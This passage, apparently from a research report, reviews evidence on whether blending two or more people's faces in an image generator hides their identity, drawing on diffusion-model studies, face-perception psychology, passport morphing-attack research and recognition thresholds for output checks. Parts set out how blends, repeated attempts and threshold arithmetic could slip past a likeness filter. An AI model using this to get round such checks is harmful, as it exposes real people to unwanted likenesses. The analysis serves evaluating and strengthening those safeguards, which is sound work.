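Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, looked for such a space in the model's weights. They customised a version of Stable Diffusion about 65,000 times, each time to draw one synthetic person. Each customisation is an adapter, a small set of about 100,000 numbers that modifies the original model. They treated every adapter as a point in a space, reduced that space to its 1,000 main directions and looked for directions that matched labels such as sex or a beard. Moving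 an adapter along one of these directions changed that attribute and left much of the person's identity intact. When they changed the eyes this way, the software's identity score averaged 0.72, compared with 0.52 when they asked for the change in the prompt.

They also sampled new points from the space, and each gave a new person who looked consistent from picture to picture. None was a copy of anyone in the collection, but each shared features with their nearest neighbours, such as a jawline, eye shape or facial hair. This supports the view that a person is a combination of features that other people share. It also suggests that erasing what makes one person recognisable could change similar people, even with methods that use sparse autoencoders to separate a model's internal activity into individual features.

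Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, returned to the same adapters and tried what they call "face algebra". They trained a network to compress each adapter into a code and rebuild it from that code. The midpoint between two people's codes gave a clean blend of the two, and the face changed smoothly as they moved from one code to the other. Adding the two codes without halving the sum overloaded the result. They judged these results by eye. The people were synthetic, so they had no friends or fans who might have recognised them.

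Grävinghoff and colleagues also moved adapters in random directions to see when the face broke down. When they changed the raw weights by three-quarters of the collection's typical spread, most pictures showed texture instead of faces. An equally large change to the compressed codes left the people recognisable. So not every point in a model's space corresponds to a person. Some paths between two people pass through other people, but a step in an arbitrary direction may not produce a face.

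Their measurements also suggest that a few features don't capture most of a person. The strongest direction in the compressed codes accounted for only 3.1% of the variation between adapters, and the top 256 together accounted for 40.9%. Some of this variation may be noise, because the original collection has only 9,256 distinct people, many of them with several adapters. But if much of it is real, a handful of adjectives will narrow down the kind of person without identifying an individual, unless one of them describes a very unusual feature.

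Grävinghoff and colleagues' smooth blends seem to conflict with Fraser's report of sharp borders between identities. Fraser varied the strength of the Monroe adapter and saw faces change abruptly from one person to another, most clearly between half and three-quarters strength. That observation comes from 15 pictures. Fraser was also moving between the ordinary model and one person, while Grävinghoff and colleagues were moving between two people in a space built for the purpose. Both results may be right for their own settings. There is little basis for assuming that a blend will generally revert to one of its sources.

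Face-recognition embeddings can be mixed as well. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) describes a method for turning these embeddings back into pictures, and the method turned points between two people's embeddings into intermediate faces. Spherical interpolation gave the smoothest results. It moves along an arc instead of a straight line, which avoids the shrinkage towards the centre that a plain average causes. The similarity score between an intermediate face and its sources depends on the recognition system's geometry, and human viewers may have an entirely different face space.

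So far a blend has meant an average, but two people can also be combined in another way. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023) treats a diffusion model's score, the direction in which the model would change a noisy picture to fit the prompt better, as a representation. It argues that a concept, such as an artistic style, corresponds to a subspace, a group of directions within this representation. An editor can change that concept by replacing the part of the representation in its subspace and leaving the rest alone.

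Suppose three numbers describe a face's hair, eyes and jaw. One actor is (2, 0, 1) and another is (0, 2, 3). Their average is (1, 1, 2), which matches neither actor on any feature. Swapping only the jaw gives (2, 0, 3), which has the first actor's exact hair and eyes and the second's exact jaw. The composite argument assumes that no feature of a blend exactly matches any one source. That holds for the average but not for a swap, which is what a user requests by asking for one actor's eyes in another's face.

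*Concept Algebra* attributes this structure to probability theory rather than to a particular kind of network, so it may well exist in newer generators. But applying it to individual people is an extrapolation, and real faces don't divide neatly into three numbers. Some of the attribute directions that Grävinghoff and colleagues found could cleanly add glasses or change a person's apparent sex, but the direction for an oval face barely changed the picture.

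### Asking for a mixture in words

Interpolation replaces two embeddings with one, but when a sentence names two people, each name keeps its own tokens, and different parts of the picture can draw on different names. Training probably encourages this, because a photograph whose caption names two people usually shows two people. So a request for a mixture could easily produce two people instead of one.

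In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion could draw Barack Obama and Anne Hathaway shaking hands as two recognisable people, but it confused the faces of Obama and the comedian Rowan Atkinson when asked to show them talking. The model can thus mix identities when the user wants them separate, so it would plausibly sometimes mix them on request. Two examples are too few to estimate a rate.

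There are better numbers for ordinary objects. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, interpolated between the embeddings of 1,000 random pairs of prompts, with one common noun in each prompt. They generated ten pictures per pair with Stable Diffusion and used software to detect which of the two things each picture showed. They counted a thing as present if it appeared in at least two of the ten pictures, and counted a blend if at least two pictures showed both things.

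| Share of first noun in the mixture | First noun present | Second noun present | Both in the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 30% | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% | 62% |
| 70% | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 90% | 100% | 27% | 26% |

At the midpoint, more than a third of the pairs produced no blend, even by this fairly generous standard. The proportions in the picture also didn't match those in the mixture. A noun with a 30% share appeared for fewer than half of the pairs, while one with a 50% share almost always appeared. If people's names behave the same way, a 70:30 blend may often look like the first person alone, which matters for any rule that permits blends below a certain percentage.

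The 62% also combines two different results. A mixture of "calf" and "cave" gave a calf standing in a cave, while "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider. Matsuhira and colleagues found that the two things were more likely to appear separately, like the calf and the cave, when they often appear together in photographs. None of these experiments tested this on people, but by analogy, two actors who are often photographed together may be more likely than a pair who never met to come out as two separate people instead of fusing into one.

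In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) compared averaging with three other ways of mixing two prompts inside the model. One switched from the first prompt to the second partway through the drawing process, another alternated between them at each step, and the third gave each prompt to a different part of the network. When 100 people ranked the results for 22 pairs, averaging came last overall, losing to the alternating method in 60% of comparisons. But when both things were of the same kind, such as a lion and a cat, no method beat averaging. Two human faces are also of the same kind, so this fits the clean midpoints that other researchers found between people.

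With the other three methods, the order of the prompts could decide which one dominated. A peacock combined with an eagle could come out as a peacock with an eagle's beak or an eagle with a peacock's feathers. The random starting noise also affected the result. For the ranking, Olearo and colleagues chose the most appealing of ten attempts for each method, so the pictures participants judged were better than a user would normally get on the first try. But users can also try ten times and keep the best one, so a restriction that holds on an average attempt may not hold against someone who repeats the request.

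One of their tests produced a likeness that nobody had asked for. They combined a portrait of an unnamed man with Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and three of the four methods changed the man's face to resemble van Gogh's self-portraits. Nothing similar happened with the other four paintings. The prompt gave the painting's title and named van Gogh only as its painter, but the model had evidently learned his face along with his style. This is direct but small-scale evidence that a model can associate a person's face with prompts that don't ask to see that person. It also means that blending a stranger's portrait with an artist's style can produce a picture of the artist.

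All the experiments on mixing objects used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is several generations old. In current chat products, the chat model may rewrite a request before passing it to the image generator. It might keep both names, or replace them with a description of a face somewhere between the two. If it replaced them, the generator would not receive either name, and the result would depend on how well it could draw a particular person from a description.

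## When people still recognise someone in a mixed face

Since the 1990s, psychologists have used morphs, which blend two face photographs in known proportions, to test whether viewers still recognise the people in a mixed face. These morphs are made with photo software and rarely combine two celebrities, so the studies are only indirect evidence about generated blends. But they measure how often viewers recognise the people, which research on image generators mostly doesn't.

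### Faces as points in a space

Valentine's *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race* (1991) proposed that people perceive each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, where less similar faces lie further apart. This "face space" resembles a generator's embedding space, but it is a model of the viewer's mind, and nobody can look up a face's coordinates in it. As Valentine, Lewis and Hills explain in *Face-space* (2014), the model does not specify the dimensions, which could be physical measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, or something more general, such as age. One simulation of how people recognise caricatures suggested that viewers use between 15 and 22 dimensions. Typical faces lie near the crowded centre, where viewers easily confuse them, while distinctive faces lie further out and have fewer neighbours.

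The model has two versions. In the norm-based version, viewers code a face by how it differs from an average face at the centre. They identify the person from the direction of the difference, and its size determines how distinctive the person looks. In the exemplar version, viewers compare a face with the individual faces they remember. They recognise someone if the new face is close enough to one remembered face and far enough from the next closest.

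The two versions predict different things for an even blend of two famous people. Suppose two actors' faces differ from the average by the same amount in unrelated directions, so that they sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). In the norm-based version, this blend is 45 degrees from each actor and, like the midpoint of two name embeddings, closer to the average than they are, so it should look a little like both and more ordinary than either. If the first actor is twice as distinctive, at (2, 0), the midpoint moves to (1, 0.5). That is 27 degrees from the first actor and 63 from the second, so the blend should look more like the first. In the simplest exemplar version, the midpoint is equally far from both actors in both cases, so the viewer should recognise neither of them or waver between the two.

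Some evidence suggests that distinctive faces do dominate. Faerber, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space*, cite an experiment by Tanaka and colleagues in which a 50:50 morph of a typical and a distinctive face looked more like the distinctive one. This doesn't rule out the exemplar version, because a more elaborate exemplar model could account for a distinctive face having few neighbours competing for the space around it.

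Both versions predict that viewers will recognise nobody in a blend of many people, as the composite argument requires. The average of ten equally distinctive, unrelated faces is only about 0.32 times as far from the centre as each of them, and each contributes a tenth of its own difference. This leaves little to indicate an identity in the norm-based version, and in the exemplar version no remembered face is much closer to the blend than the others. Such a face would still be unusual, because few real people are average on every dimension. Valentine and colleagues use this to explain why averaged faces are strikingly attractive although attractive faces are rare. A blend of ten film stars might therefore look like a good-looking stranger, unless the ten share a striking feature, which averaging would preserve.

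### Anti-faces

A well-known experiment from 2001, which Ross and Palmeri (2016) discuss in *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects*, tested how much the average face matters. The participants learned to identify four men: Adam, Jim, John and Henry. The experimenters had averaged 200 faces, and for each man they drew a line through face space from his face to the average and out the other side. Dakin and Omigie (2009), in *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity*, give a formula for the faces along such a line, which can be written as:

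x = average + (W/100)(face − average)

W is the identity strength. At 100 the formula gives the person's own face, at 0 the average face, and above 100 a caricature. At −100 it gives the "anti-face", which differs from the average in exactly the opposite way. If Adam has a wide jaw, anti-Adam has a narrow one. An anti-face looks like a normal face belonging to someone else.

The participants saw each test face for a fifth of a second and chose which of the four men it most resembled. They were almost always right once the identity strength reached about a third. Their threshold, roughly halfway between guessing and their best performance, was only 11%. Then they repeated the task after looking at an anti-face for five seconds. Looking at anti-Adam lowered the strength they needed to identify Adam by about 12.5 percentage points. It also made them identify the average face as Adam in more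 than 60% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Looking at a different man's anti-face didn't help them identify Adam.

Each person in a blend of ten contributes 10%, so the blend would barely hide them if the 11% threshold applied to all viewers. But the participants had practised on the same four faces, most of them for many hours, and had to choose one of the four. Someone who could answer with any name, or none, would presumably need a much stronger resemblance.

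Many psychologists took the experiment as evidence for the norm-based version because the shift ran along a line through the average. Ross and Palmeri disagree, because an exemplar model and two norm-based models all reproduced the result in their simulations. A later experiment added lines that did not pass through the average, and the exemplar model and only one of the norm-based models reproduced its results. The exemplar model stores no average, but it can reproduce the shift because the faces it stores cluster around one. It therefore remains unclear which of the two predictions for a blend of two people is better supported. The original experiment does show that whom a viewer sees in an ambiguous face can depend on what they were looking at a moment earlier.

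### The switch near the middle

When a sequence of morphs changes from one person to another in equal steps, viewers who know both people usually see the first person, then the second, with a fairly quick switch near the middle. Psychologists call this categorical perception. They usually test for it by checking whether people are better at telling two neighbouring morphs apart when the two fall on opposite sides of the switch than when they fall on the same side, even though the physical difference is the same. Beale and Keil (1995), in *Categorical effects in the perception of faces*, found this pattern with morphs between familiar faces.

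Researchers disagree about whether categorical perception also occurs with strangers' faces. In *Face familiarity, distinctiveness, and categorical perception*, Angeli, Davidoff and Valentine found it only for familiar faces in four experiments, and suggested that a distinctive face at one end of the sequence can produce a similar-looking effect. *Categorical Perception for Unfamiliar Faces* reports that it appears once people have learned the original faces well enough. On either view, one would expect it with celebrities' faces, which audiences know well.

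Recordings from single brain cells suggest that the switch is not just a habit in how people answer. *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* reports recordings from neurons that responded to one familiar person and not to another, made while participants viewed morphs of the two. Showing other faces first biased which person participants saw in the same morph. The neurons' activity followed the participant's answer more than the picture's features, and in most cases resembled the response to an unmorphed photograph. A viewer who recognises someone in a blend may therefore see that person fully, rather than a faint or partial version of them.

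The composite argument is weaker when viewers know both people, because an even blend may look to them like one of the two, and they may disagree about which one.

### A friend mixed with a stranger

Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues (2020), in *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, tested whether knowing one of the two people in a blended face changes the point at which viewers switch from seeing one to seeing the other. Familiarity could plausibly move that point either way. People recognise friends even in squashed or degraded photographs, so they might be quick to see a friend in an ambiguous face. But they also know the friend's face well enough to notice how the blend differs from it.

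Chauhan and colleagues tested 16 graduate students at Dartmouth College but excluded one because of a recording error. Each morph blended the face of one of three fellow students, whom all the participants knew, with the face of one of three similar-looking strangers. All the photographs were greyscale and taken in the same studio with the same lighting. Participants saw a morph for one second, then the two original faces side by side, and pressed a key to choose the face the morph resembled more. They saw each morph 12 times.

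In a control condition, both people were strangers. The choice of which stranger to count was arbitrary, so Chauhan and colleagues averaged the results over both choices, which fixes the midpoint at exactly 50%. A second experiment tested 15 women, each with photographs of her own friends. The table shows how often participants chose the friend or, in the control, the stranger whose share of the mixed face is in the first column.

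| Person's share of the morph | Friend mixed with stranger | Two strangers (control) | Friend mixed with stranger, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 41.3% | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| 60% | 79.1% | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 94.3% |
| 80% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
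| 90% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 98.0% |

At the midpoint of the first experiment, participants chose the friend 41.3% of the time, 8.7 percentage points less often than in the control. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 1.1 to 17.6 points, so this result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but the second experiment found a larger effect in the same direction. The effect was larger still when the morph mixed a stranger's face with the participant's own, which participants chose only 30.2% of the time at the midpoint. People seem to be stricter about faces they know well, at least when those faces are mixed with someone else's.

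The steepness of the change may matter more for restrictions than the 8.7 points. As the friend's share of the face rose from 30% to 70%, participants went from rarely answering that it was the friend to almost always doing so.

These percentages don't show how many people would name the friend if they came across the picture by chance. Participants had to choose between two faces and could not answer "neither", so even if a morph looked like nobody, each person would still have been chosen some of the time. The percentages can also understate recognition, because someone may see their friend clearly in a morph and still decide that it looks slightly more like the stranger. To measure unprompted recognition, an experimenter would have to show the morph alone, ask who it was and accept "nobody" as an answer. They would also need to include pictures of strangers, to find out how often people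 see a friend who isn't there.

### Passport photographs of two people at once

Checking a passport is closer to judging a likeness, because the officer compares one person with one picture and can reject the match. Two people can exploit this check by sharing a passport that shows a morph of their faces. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 participants to play passport officers. Each compared photographs of travellers with passport photographs showing the traveller, someone else or a morph of the two. Participants accepted 50:50 morphs 68% of the time, compared with 91% for genuine photographs and 8% for photographs of someone else. They accepted morphs weighted 70% towards the traveller about as often as genuine photographs.

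Robertson and colleagues then repeated the test with 42 new participants, who first read a short explanation of morphing and learned to look for signs such as the ghostly outline of a second face. These participants accepted only 21% of the 50:50 morphs. The instructions helped people spot editing without changing how much the pictures looked like the travellers, so the result is encouraging for passport offices but provides little evidence about likeness. Participants could now also answer "morph", and someone who thought the picture looked like the traveller but noticed a ghostly outline would have chosen that answer.

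In a third experiment, 20 volunteers tried to unlock a Samsung Galaxy S3 phone with their faces. The phone unlocked on 91.8% of attempts when the stored photograph was the volunteer's own, on 27% when it was a 50:50 morph of the volunteer and another person, and never when it was the other person's. The phone was an old consumer model, so these results are a poor guide to how the recognition software in a modern output check would treat a blend.

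Later work cast doubt on how reliably instructions help. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) asked 80 people to pick out digitally altered faces from sets of ten photographs. Participants found 48% of the morphs at first. After written guidance, one group found 71%, and the other, which also practised with feedback, found 79%. But these were the same kind of morphs as before, with the ghostly outlines still in them.

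Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, removed the outlines with photo-editing software and repeated the training experiment, but training no longer helped. When participants had to pick the morph from a pair of photographs, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. A generator draws a blend as a single new face, so its pictures are probably more like these retouched morphs than like the earlier ones.

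Kramer and colleagues also tested retouched 50:50 morphs in person. Forty-seven students approached 1,410 strangers on a university campus, showed each one small photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers said yes to 83% of genuine photographs, 49% of morphs and 16% of photographs of the other person in the pair. Of the 470 people who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like computer manipulation when asked whether they had a reason to reject it as an ID photo. After reading some tips, 64% of the people who had seen a morph said their picture was one, but so did 36% of those who had seen a genuine photograph.

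Success also varied widely around the 49% average. Some students' morphs convinced nobody, and others convinced everyone who saw them. In 19 pairs, both people presented the same morph, and only one pair had equal success with it. Kramer and colleagues thought that the more distinctive person might have the advantage, as in the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues. They found a weak correlation in that direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. A 50:50 blend of two faces doesn't necessarily resemble both people equally.

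This is the best evidence here against the third premise of the composite argument, that nobody can attribute an even blend to a particular person. Roughly half of the viewers made such an attribution, with no second face to choose from. But the person was standing in front of them and had suggested the answer. Kramer and colleagues also mostly paired people who already looked somewhat alike, so viewers might be less likely to recognise either actor in a blend of two who look very different.

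### From friends and passports to celebrities

Lopsided blends still look like the person who contributes most, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to celebrities. At a 70% share, participants nearly always chose the friend, and the mock passport officers accepted the picture about as often as a real one. If a finished picture is 70% one actor, most people who know the actor's face will probably see it as a likeness. The 70% refers to the finished picture, though, and a generator may not reproduce the proportions a user asks for.

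An even blend is harder to predict, because fame may make a face either more or less likely to dominate. Faerber and colleagues asked 24 German students to rate how typical the faces of David Beckham, Leonardo DiCaprio, John Travolta and Nicolas Cage looked, along with their anti-faces. An anti-face differs from the average face by the same amount as the original, but in the opposite direction. The students rated the celebrities as much less typical than their anti-faces, but saw no such difference for four Austrian celebrities they didn't know. Familiarity thus seems to make a face look more distinctive, and distinctive faces tend to dominate blends. But Chauhan and colleagues found that when a friend's face is blended evenly with a stranger's, viewers tend to see the stranger. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger for a film star, or what happens when the viewer knows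 both people equally well.

Recognition also depends on the audience. Valentine and colleagues explain that people's face space is tuned to the faces they have had to learn to tell apart, so they usually recognise faces of their own ethnicity better than others. The same blend may be an obvious likeness in the country where an actor is famous and a generic face elsewhere. A caption can also affect recognition, because someone who reads that a picture mixes two named actors is in much the same position as a participant with two faces on the screen, and will probably recognise at least one of them.

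Research on elections suggests that a famous face may influence people even when it makes up so little of a blend that few would be expected to identify it. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, blended candidates' faces with those of more than 1,000 voters. The voters didn't notice the manipulation, but tended to prefer unfamiliar candidates who looked like them. Stanford Magazine describes a related online experiment in which better-known politicians' faces made up 20% or 40% of the faces of invented candidates. Increasing Hillary Clinton's share raised support for a candidate called Vaughn in every condition, while increasing any other politician's share reduced it. Neither experiment shows that viewers recognised a politician in the blend, but an advertiser could conceivably benefit from including an actor's face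 in a blend that a recognition test would allow.

The experiments with morphs also leave out much of what makes a celebrity recognisable. Chauhan and colleagues used grey studio portraits. Kramer and colleagues had people hold their hair back and edited out their jewellery. These controls are sensible for studying faces, but people don't usually see celebrities that way, and the face alone is not a fully reliable cue. *The first comprehensive case study of early-emerging prosopometamorphopsia*, about a person who sees faces as distorted, includes results for a comparison group without the condition. Shown photographs cropped closely around the face, these participants identified only 74.3% of the celebrities they knew. When they had to tell a named celebrity from a lookalike, they were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

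If people miss about a quarter of unaltered famous faces without the hair and clothes, adding these back could make someone in a blend much easier to recognise. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often viewers would recognise someone in a generated picture, which can include a famous haircut, a costume and a film set. When a user asks for a mixture of two actors, viewers may recognise the actor whose hair and costume appear in the picture, even if the face is closer to the other actor's.

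## When face-recognition software still matches a mixed face

An output check that compares faces relies on recognition software rather than human judgment, and this software should ignore hair and costume. The software compares embeddings, so how much of a person a blend can contain before it matches them depends partly on geometry. Research on passport fraud shows how far the geometry holds for actual pictures. These results apply only loosely to OpenAI's multimodal checker, which judges pictures in a different way.

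### The arithmetic of a blend

Suppose n people have embeddings of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and someone averages them. The average has a dot product of 1/n with each person's embedding, because the other people's shares contribute nothing. The average itself has a length of 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine similarity:

similarity to each source = (1/n) ÷ (1/√n) = 1/√n

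An even blend of two people therefore scores 0.71 with each of them. The score falls to 0.58 for three people, 0.50 for four and 0.41 for six. At an illustrative match threshold of 0.40, a blend of six people would still match all of them, but a blend of seven would score 0.38 and match none.

In an uneven blend of two people, someone with a share of w scores w/√(w² + (1 − w)²). A 70/30 mix scores 0.92 with the first person and 0.39 with the second, so at a threshold of 0.40 only the first matches. The same formulas show how much depends on the threshold:

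| Match threshold | Share a person needs in a blend of two | Most people who can all match one even blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | About 19% | 18 |
| 0.40 | Just over 30% | 6 |
| 0.60 | About 43% | 2 |
| 0.75 | About 53% | None: an even blend matches nobody |

These scores are also the highest that any picture can reach with both people at once. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, define the worst case for a recognition system as the embedding that is as close as possible to both people. If θ is the angle between the two people's embeddings, this point scores cos(θ/2) with each, which is 0.71 when θ is a right angle.

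Right angles are a reasonable approximation for the embeddings of most strangers, but those of people who look alike are closer together. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) report that only about one in a thousand pairs of different people in a standard test set scored above 0.2316 on a recogniser called EdgeFace. If every pair in a group has a similarity of s, an even blend of n of them scores √((1 + (n − 1)s)/n) with each. With s at 0.1, a blend of fifteen people could score 0.40 with each of them, compared with six people if their embeddings were at right angles. The score would also never fall below √0.1, or about 0.32, however many people were blended. At a threshold of 0.23, an average of a thousand such people would match every one of them, though a viewer would be unlikely to recognise anyone in it.

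Another assumption has the opposite effect, making the scores too high. The formulas compare the blend with the same embeddings that went into it, whereas a check would normally use a different photograph of the person. Suppose two photographs of one person score 0.7 with each other, and the differences between them are unrelated to the other people in the blend. Every score then falls to 70% of its value, and only three people can pass 0.40.

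The largest assumption is that a generator will draw the face corresponding to the computed midpoint, and this has to be tested with pictures.

### Tests with passport photographs

The best tests come from research on a type of passport fraud that Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described in *The Magic Passport* (2014). Someone with a clean record applies for a passport using a photo that blends their face with that of a person who can't travel freely. Kramer and colleagues explain that this morph looks enough like the applicant to pass a comparison with earlier photographs on file. The other person then travels on a genuine document, so watermarks and special inks don't reveal the fraud.

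Researchers usually report the share of morphs that match both people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of recognition software, produced one of the largest samples. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, describe 40,799 even morphs of 81,598 people, each paired with someone of the same sex and birthplace and almost the same age. They compared each morph with other photographs of both people, using several recognisers set so that one pair of strangers in a thousand would match. The same 52.4% of morphs matched both people on every recogniser, so each recogniser on its own must have matched at least that many. The pairing by age, sex and birthplace probably raised this figure, and morphs of two actors who look very different might match both less often.

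Kelly and colleagues compared computed midpoints between two faces with pictures made to approximate them. For 506 pairs of similar-looking people, the midpoint always matched both people on all three recognisers tested. The researchers then trained a network to draw faces close to one recogniser's midpoints. On that recogniser, every picture matched both people. On the other two, only 34% and 48% of the pictures did, rising to 43% and 61% after the researchers refined each picture. Conventional photo morphs of the same people did better on those two, at 63% and 85%. A face that is halfway between two people for one recogniser may not be halfway for another, so a blend has no single proportion that every check would measure.

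Software can also match a face to someone people wouldn't recognise in it. Kelly and colleagues trained the network to make each picture look to humans like only one of the two people, yet the software matched it to the other person too. They engineered this effect, and an ordinary generator is unlikely to produce it so consistently by accident. Still, a reported match doesn't always mean that people would see the likeness, which is what matters to the person depicted.

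How the generator represents faces matters at least as much. In *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) tested several kinds of blend on two recognisers, again set to wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of strangers. They made some blends by averaging the codes that StyleGAN, an image generator trained here on faces, uses for two people. Between 1% and 10% of these blends matched both people when the codes were compact, and 60% to 72% did when the codes were larger and could describe a face in more detail. When the researchers instead generated faces to fit the midpoint between the recogniser's own codes for the two people, 75% to 98% matched both, though the pictures were blurry outside the face. With a version of this method that produced more realistic pictures, only 16% to 52% did.

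In those figures, a mixed face counts as a success if it matched at least one photograph of each person. With one randomly chosen photograph of each, the 60% to 72% success rate falls to between 40% and 63%. An output check should therefore catch more blends if it has several reference pictures of an actor instead of one.

Mixing two names in a text-to-image model is closer to averaging StyleGAN's codes than to aiming for a recogniser's midpoint. The gap between 1% and 72% suggests that nobody can predict from geometry alone whether such a blend will match its sources. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) supports a weaker claim. It treats a morph's embedding as lying somewhere in the region between those of its two sources, and cites earlier studies in which morphs matched both people with high scores. None of the match rates here come from blends of three or more people, so the limit of six still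 rests on arithmetic alone.

### A weakness at the border, a strength in a check

A border agency wants its software to reject a morph, because the traveller is only one of the people in it. An output check should instead recognise a protected person even when someone has mixed their face with another. The tendency to match morphs, which passport researchers call a vulnerability, is therefore roughly what an output check needs.

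From this point of view, some of NIST's more worrying results are encouraging. Ngan and colleagues found that more accurate recognisers tend to be more vulnerable to morphs. A recogniser that rarely misses a person in a poor photograph has learned to accept partial evidence, and a blend supplies partial evidence of two people. In a later presentation, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, gave the rates for particular programs, with the threshold set so that only one pair of strangers in 10,000 would match:

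| Recogniser | Morphs that matched both people | Genuine matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| One accurate recogniser | 24% | Under 1% |
| Another general-purpose recogniser | 39% | 1.2% |
| One designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The last program matches fewer morphs than the other two, which would suit a border agency, but it also turns away one genuine traveller in nine. In an output check, it would miss more blends and more ordinary likenesses. The other two programs' rates may understate how many blends a check would catch, because they count only morphs that matched both people. A check needs to match only one protected person, and the share of morphs that match at least one of the two must be at least as high as the share that match both.

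Recognisers don't seem to be getting worse at matching mixed faces. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a 2026 talk by Mei Ngan of NIST about five leading developers. Their programs miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but they are only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all. The same outlet's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes early research by Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna that points to some improvement, though morphs are also becoming harder to deal with. Franco's measure counts how many photographs match a morph on how many systems, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. If border agencies eventually get recognisers that reject morphs, the same products may become less effective for companies that use them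 to protect likenesses.

### Recognising that a face is a blend

A check could instead try to detect the blending itself. Single-image detectors look for traces left by morphing, such as odd skin texture or irregularities around the iris. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photograph in a hundred. Ngan and Grother (2025) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's current guidance, that the detectors now work on the kinds of morph they were trained on but are often very poor on unfamiliar kinds.

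Even a perfect detector of this sort would be poorly suited to an image generator. All of a generator's faces are synthetic, so traces of manipulation wouldn't distinguish blends from its other faces. The restrictions also don't forbid blending itself, and a user who mixes two invented faces hasn't harmed anyone.

Differential detectors are more relevant, because they compare the suspect picture with a trusted photograph of one of the people who might be in it. At the same rate of one false alarm per hundred, the best one in NIST's 2022 tests missed between 9% and 36% of morphs, depending on the kind of morph. At one false alarm per thousand, that detector missed all of them. By 2026, according to Biometric Update, a leading detector caught about 72% at one false alarm per hundred. That would be useful to an agency that already knows whose passport it is holding. An output check starts without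 a name, so it would have to compare each picture with photographs of everyone it protects.

NIST's guidance suggests that an in-between similarity score from any recogniser may also indicate a morph, because two photographs of the same person usually score high and photographs of different people score low. The arithmetic above predicts this. But Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality also lower the score of a genuine match, and a close relative might raise the score of a false one. An in-between score may justify a closer look, but it can't establish that a face is a blend.

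The closest parallel to an output check is a search through a large database. Ngan and colleagues searched for morphs among photographs of 1.6 million people and trained a classifier on the two highest scores that each search returned. The results depended mostly on whose photographs were on file:

| Photographs on file | Morphs caught at 1 false alarm per 1,000 | At 1 per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
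| One each of the applicant and the other person | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant only | 65% | 77% |
| None of the applicant | 0.2% | Not given in the summary |

These are the best results among the classifiers tested, and they cover only morphs that had already matched both people on several recognisers. A collection with weaker blends would probably give lower figures. The last row matters most for restrictions on likeness, because a check that compares faces can only find people in its reference set. When the database held no photographs of the applicant, the classifier flagged morphs at barely twice the rate of genuine pictures.

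NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, now includes a test of software that tries to recover the original faces from a morph. If such software works well, a check could search for each recovered face separately and might find a person whose share of the blend was too small to match directly. The software could also produce recognisable faces of people who were never in the picture, causing more false matches.

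### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on the purpose. NIST writes in a set of slides on face recognition that the owner of a system sets the threshold "to implement a policy". For an output check, a lower threshold detects weaker blends but also blocks more innocent faces. In the arithmetic example, lowering it from 0.40 to 0.23 would detect a person who contributed a fifth of a two-person blend, but would also match many more strangers.

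Checking against more protected people produces more false matches. Suppose a check compares each generated face with 1,000 people, at a threshold where one pair of strangers in a thousand matches. If the comparisons are independent, an invented face has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of matching at least one of them, so the check would block most of the invented faces users asked for. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would require a threshold where only one pair of strangers in a million matches, and fewer blends would reach it. A check that protects a handful of stars can therefore be much more sensitive than one that protects every public figure, without blocking more invented faces.

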